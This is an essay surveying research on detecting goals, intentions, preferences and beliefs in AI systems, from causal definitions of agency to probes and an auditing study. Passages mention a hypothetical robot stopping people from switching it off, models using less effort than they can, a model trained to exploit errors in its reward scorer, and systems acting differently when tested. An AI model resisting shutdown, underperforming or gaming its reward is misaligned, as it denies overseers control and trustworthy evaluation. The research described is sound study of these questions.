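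The result depends on which explanations are on the list. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "avoid walls" wasn't one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions. They also considered counting every possible program as a device, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. But a device program can then contain a complete planner, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however much the agent does, and this puts a fixed limit on the evidence for agency. They suggest using a prior that also penalises slow programs.

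A thermostat comes out about even. "If it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a plug chosen by a plumber. Watching the rock won't reveal the difference, but widening the pipe will, because the plumber would choose a bigger plug and the rock would stay the same.

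Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets to the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left with probability 0.30. An experimenter can find out what the mouse is after in three steps, giving it time to learn after each change.

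1. Change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Going left is now the better choice, and the mouse switches to it.
2. Restore the ice and move the cheese to the left 90% of the time. The mouse switches again.
3. Hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and change the ice again. The mouse no longer reacts, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

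Kenton and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that takes the results of such interventions and produces a causal graph with the decisions and goals marked. They proved that the graph is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the interventions.

A thermostat isn't an agent on this definition. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same goes for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which can't adapt once training has ended. Language models are harder to classify, because their weights are also fixed after training, but someone can tell them in a prompt that the situation has changed.

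The definition has been useful for checking other safety arguments. Some researchers had proposed training a recommender system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers would probably fit the user model to past clicks. The way people's opinions respond to recommendations would then affect the model and, through it, the recommender's policy. The diagram in the original argument didn't show this connection.

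The classification depends on which variables the researcher includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will mark the mouse's position as its goal. The algorithm also treats two agents that share a goal as one agent. Others seem to find the definition helpful, since *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts its own account of agency from it.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's criterion and made it a matter of degree. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For example, if a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes to it 80% of the time, one can predict its choices better by assuming that it is pursuing the cheese than by guessing.

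1. Write down the goal as a utility function, say 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, find the most random behaviour that achieves that level. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence.
3. Choose the level that predicts the real mouse best. Here it is the one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.
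4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss.

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the mouse's behaviour.

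In MacDermott and colleagues' simulations of an agent walking near a cliff in the wind, the score fell as the agent made more random moves. It also fell when the target area was larger. The second result makes sense because success at an easy task is only weak evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal.

As before, the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. A system's score can be misleadingly low if the researcher doesn't think of the variable it really pursues. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. For large problems, calculating the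 score may need too much computation.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition in detail, finds related problems in attempts to locate goals inside a network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation also depends on which variables someone measures but is still a fact about those variables. However, people who disagree about an AI system would first need to agree on the variables, and none of the proposals gives a rule for choosing them.

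### What an agent intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines when an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

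Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 60, so the fire gains him 40 and doing nothing gains him 0. If he were sure to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, more than the 40 from the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

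The definition also counts necessary means as intended. If a robot has to stop people from switching it off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to stop them, since it would skip that step if nobody were going to switch it off. Like Cohen and Levesque's definition, this one is reductive, but it builds intention out of utilities and causal beliefs.

Nobody can look up the utilities of a neural network, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural test of whether the system acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They proved that the two definitions agree for a system that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

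One of their cases is a program that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the far right, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route.

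They also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. Because its answer changed once help was coming, GPT-4 had, by the definition, intended him to get medical help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

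Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so on a simple reading it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may have inferred from the extra sentence what the text was about, or that the sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Researchers can move a coin in a game without changing anything else, but in a conversation they can guarantee an outcome only by adding words, which can affect the answer for other reasons. These were also single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond in the same way.

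### Do language models try as hard as they can?

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

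One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with errors of around 10%. To estimate what full effort would achieve, they separately asked the model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers 17 and the model's towers 16.5, the model scores 0.75.

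They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks, with 30 runs for each setting. Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

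The scores reflected something other than skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower it was told to build, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower, so it scored lower than less skilled models. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a stable trait, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

Everitt and colleagues measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case stopping early would serve a different goal. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the experiment excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

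### Preferences that predict choices

*Utility Engineering* looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. It had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a score $\theta_i$ to each outcome. In the fitted model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the language model picks outcome $i$ over $j$ when

$$\theta_i + \epsilon_i > \theta_j + \epsilon_j$$

where $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ are random noise. If the scores differ by one standard deviation of the combined noise, it picks the better outcome 84% of the time. *Utility Engineering* reported that more capable models make more coherent choices, and took this as a sign that value systems emerge as models improve.

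The fitting works well on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it with seven models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. But the paper also used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and reports a gap between the utilities and what the models did. A model can rank an outcome highly without having much incentive to pursue it.

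A single ranking may also be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. Suppose a model picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. If it had one ranking, with equal noise for every outcome, it should pick A over C about 98% of the time, so noise alone can't explain a model that usually picks C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more inconsistency of this kind than noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. A mixture of rankings predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. Such a mixture can produce circular preferences. If a model ranks the outcomes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time.

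This is compatible with the 94.4%, because one ranking can predict most choices while the exceptions still follow a pattern. The exceptions matter if somebody can exploit them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if an AI agent's choices are circular, a trading partner could drain money from whoever the agent works for. The paper also found that the models' preferences changed with how the options were presented.

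Most of these tests have no consequences for the model, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models from ten companies choose between tasks and then do the ones they had chosen. All twenty had similar preferences over questions and over tasks from various occupations. Similar training may explain this, so the agreement doesn't show that the preferences are deeply held. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose depends partly on how researchers ask.

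*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate a language model's preferences from its mistakes. It combines fifteen sets of choice tasks, most of them from economics, and assumes that a model sometimes answers at random and otherwise tends to choose the better option. The estimated preferences depend on that assumption.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

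In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of planning, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably pick out the right one. For example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese may want cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would serve its goal. Both explanations are about equally simple to describe. The mouse may also have no goal and simply move towards the smell.

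In practice, researchers assume the system is fairly competent. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a network to infer an agent's desires, beliefs and current goal from its movements. The network chooses from a fixed list of goals and beliefs, and the paper acknowledges that the first part of a route fits several explanations. The paper also assumes that agents take nearly the shortest route, since a deliberately misleading route would break the link between an agent's movements and its goal.

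Experiments can rule out some of the goals that might explain a system's behaviour. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" both fitted everything the program did in training, and moving the coin separated them. But an experimenter can only separate goals she has thought of. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently when nobody is testing it, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

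### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A system's behavior depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. A system that moves away from an object may lack the goal of reaching it, or may have a false belief about where the object is. Researchers therefore try to read beliefs from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to use those numbers to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true.

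A probe can find information in a neural network that the network never uses. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, before anyone treats it as a belief.

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model could be expected to know.
- Coherence: it doesn't treat a statement and its negation as both true, for example.
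- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to say or do.

A year earlier, they had found that probes that distinguished true statements from false ones could fail when "not" was added to the sentence. The probes had presumably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers set a more ambitious target in his 2025 essay "Propositional Interpretability in AI". He wants methods that reveal a system's attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that a bridge is closed or having the goal of getting a user to cross it. His ideal is "thought logging", a running record of all the system's important attitudes. Current methods fall well short. A probe finds only what it was trained to find, and unguided tools tend to find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge,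 without showing what the network believes about them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a target on grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, with the whole map in the prompt. Its behaviour was fairly goal-directed, with 97.3% of its moves optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

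It also sometimes went after keys it didn't need. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with making progress in games. The runs with a door couldn't have shown on their own whether the key was just a means to an end.

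They then trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the target close to their real positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for its target using a slightly inaccurate internal map.

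That evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so many mistakes will be optimal on a wrong map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where such chance matches are less likely, the share was 37.4%. Overall, the real map also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. The reconstructed map did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the model and the target, but more candidates make a match easier anyway.

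The probe did worst on the fourth standard, use. If the model relies on an internal map, changing that map should change its moves. Replacing the activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect. Replacements worked only when they covered all the layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. So the probe could read the information, but this experiment doesn't show that the model used it in the form the probe found.

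How well internal evidence matches behaviour can also change as the model reasons. After the model had reasoned about its next move, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A researcher who looked only at that later stage might conclude that the model had a poor idea of where it was, although it was about to make a sensible move.

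### Applying the historical factors

Three conditions best distinguished the older ideas that became technical methods from those that didn't: demand from outside philosophy, feasible computation, and an agreed test. The newer proposals meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| Proposal | Outside demand | Affordable | Agreed test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | partly | partly | no | formal theory |
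| Causal definition of agents | yes | partly | partly | formal theory |
| Degree of goal-directedness | partly | no | no | formal theory |
| Definition of intention | yes | partly | no | formal theory |
| Effort relative to ability | yes | yes | partly | formal theory |
| Utilities fitted to choices | yes | yes | partly | deployed tool, in research |
| Beliefs read by probes | yes | yes | partly | deployed tool, in research |

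It is hard to judge how much demand for this work comes from outside philosophy, because much of the worry about AI systems with goals of their own came from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. But a programmer whose game-playing program ignores the coin has a problem even if she has never read any philosophy. AI developers now work on such questions too. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, Anthropic has reported its models' revealed preferences in the documents it publishes with new models, though only on a few dimensions.

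The proposals differ more clearly in how much computation they need. Fitting utilities takes many short questions, and training a probe takes little compute. The causal definition requires changing every mechanism in a system and letting the system adapt each time, which is practical in a simulation but rarely outside one. Strictly applied, the definition of intention requires checking every smaller set of outcomes that might explain an action, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible even for CoinRun. The measure based on predicting behaviour has so far run only on small grids.

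Nearly all of them lack an agreed test. Fitted utilities do predict further choices of the same kind, but users care more about what a model will do in a different situation, and there the results from 2026 are discouraging. Everitt and colleagues would like to see the measure of effort tested on hundreds of tasks across dozens of fields before anyone treats it as an established trait. The explosives case can be read in two ways, and even those who proposed the definition of intention can't say whether it gave the right answer there.

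One way to test methods for attributing goals is to give a model a known goal and see whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it by searching the training data, examining the model's activations and questioning the model. The teams didn't need a definition of agency, and everyone could agree on who had succeeded. Researchers could use the same set-up to test whether any of the formal measures helps, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training.
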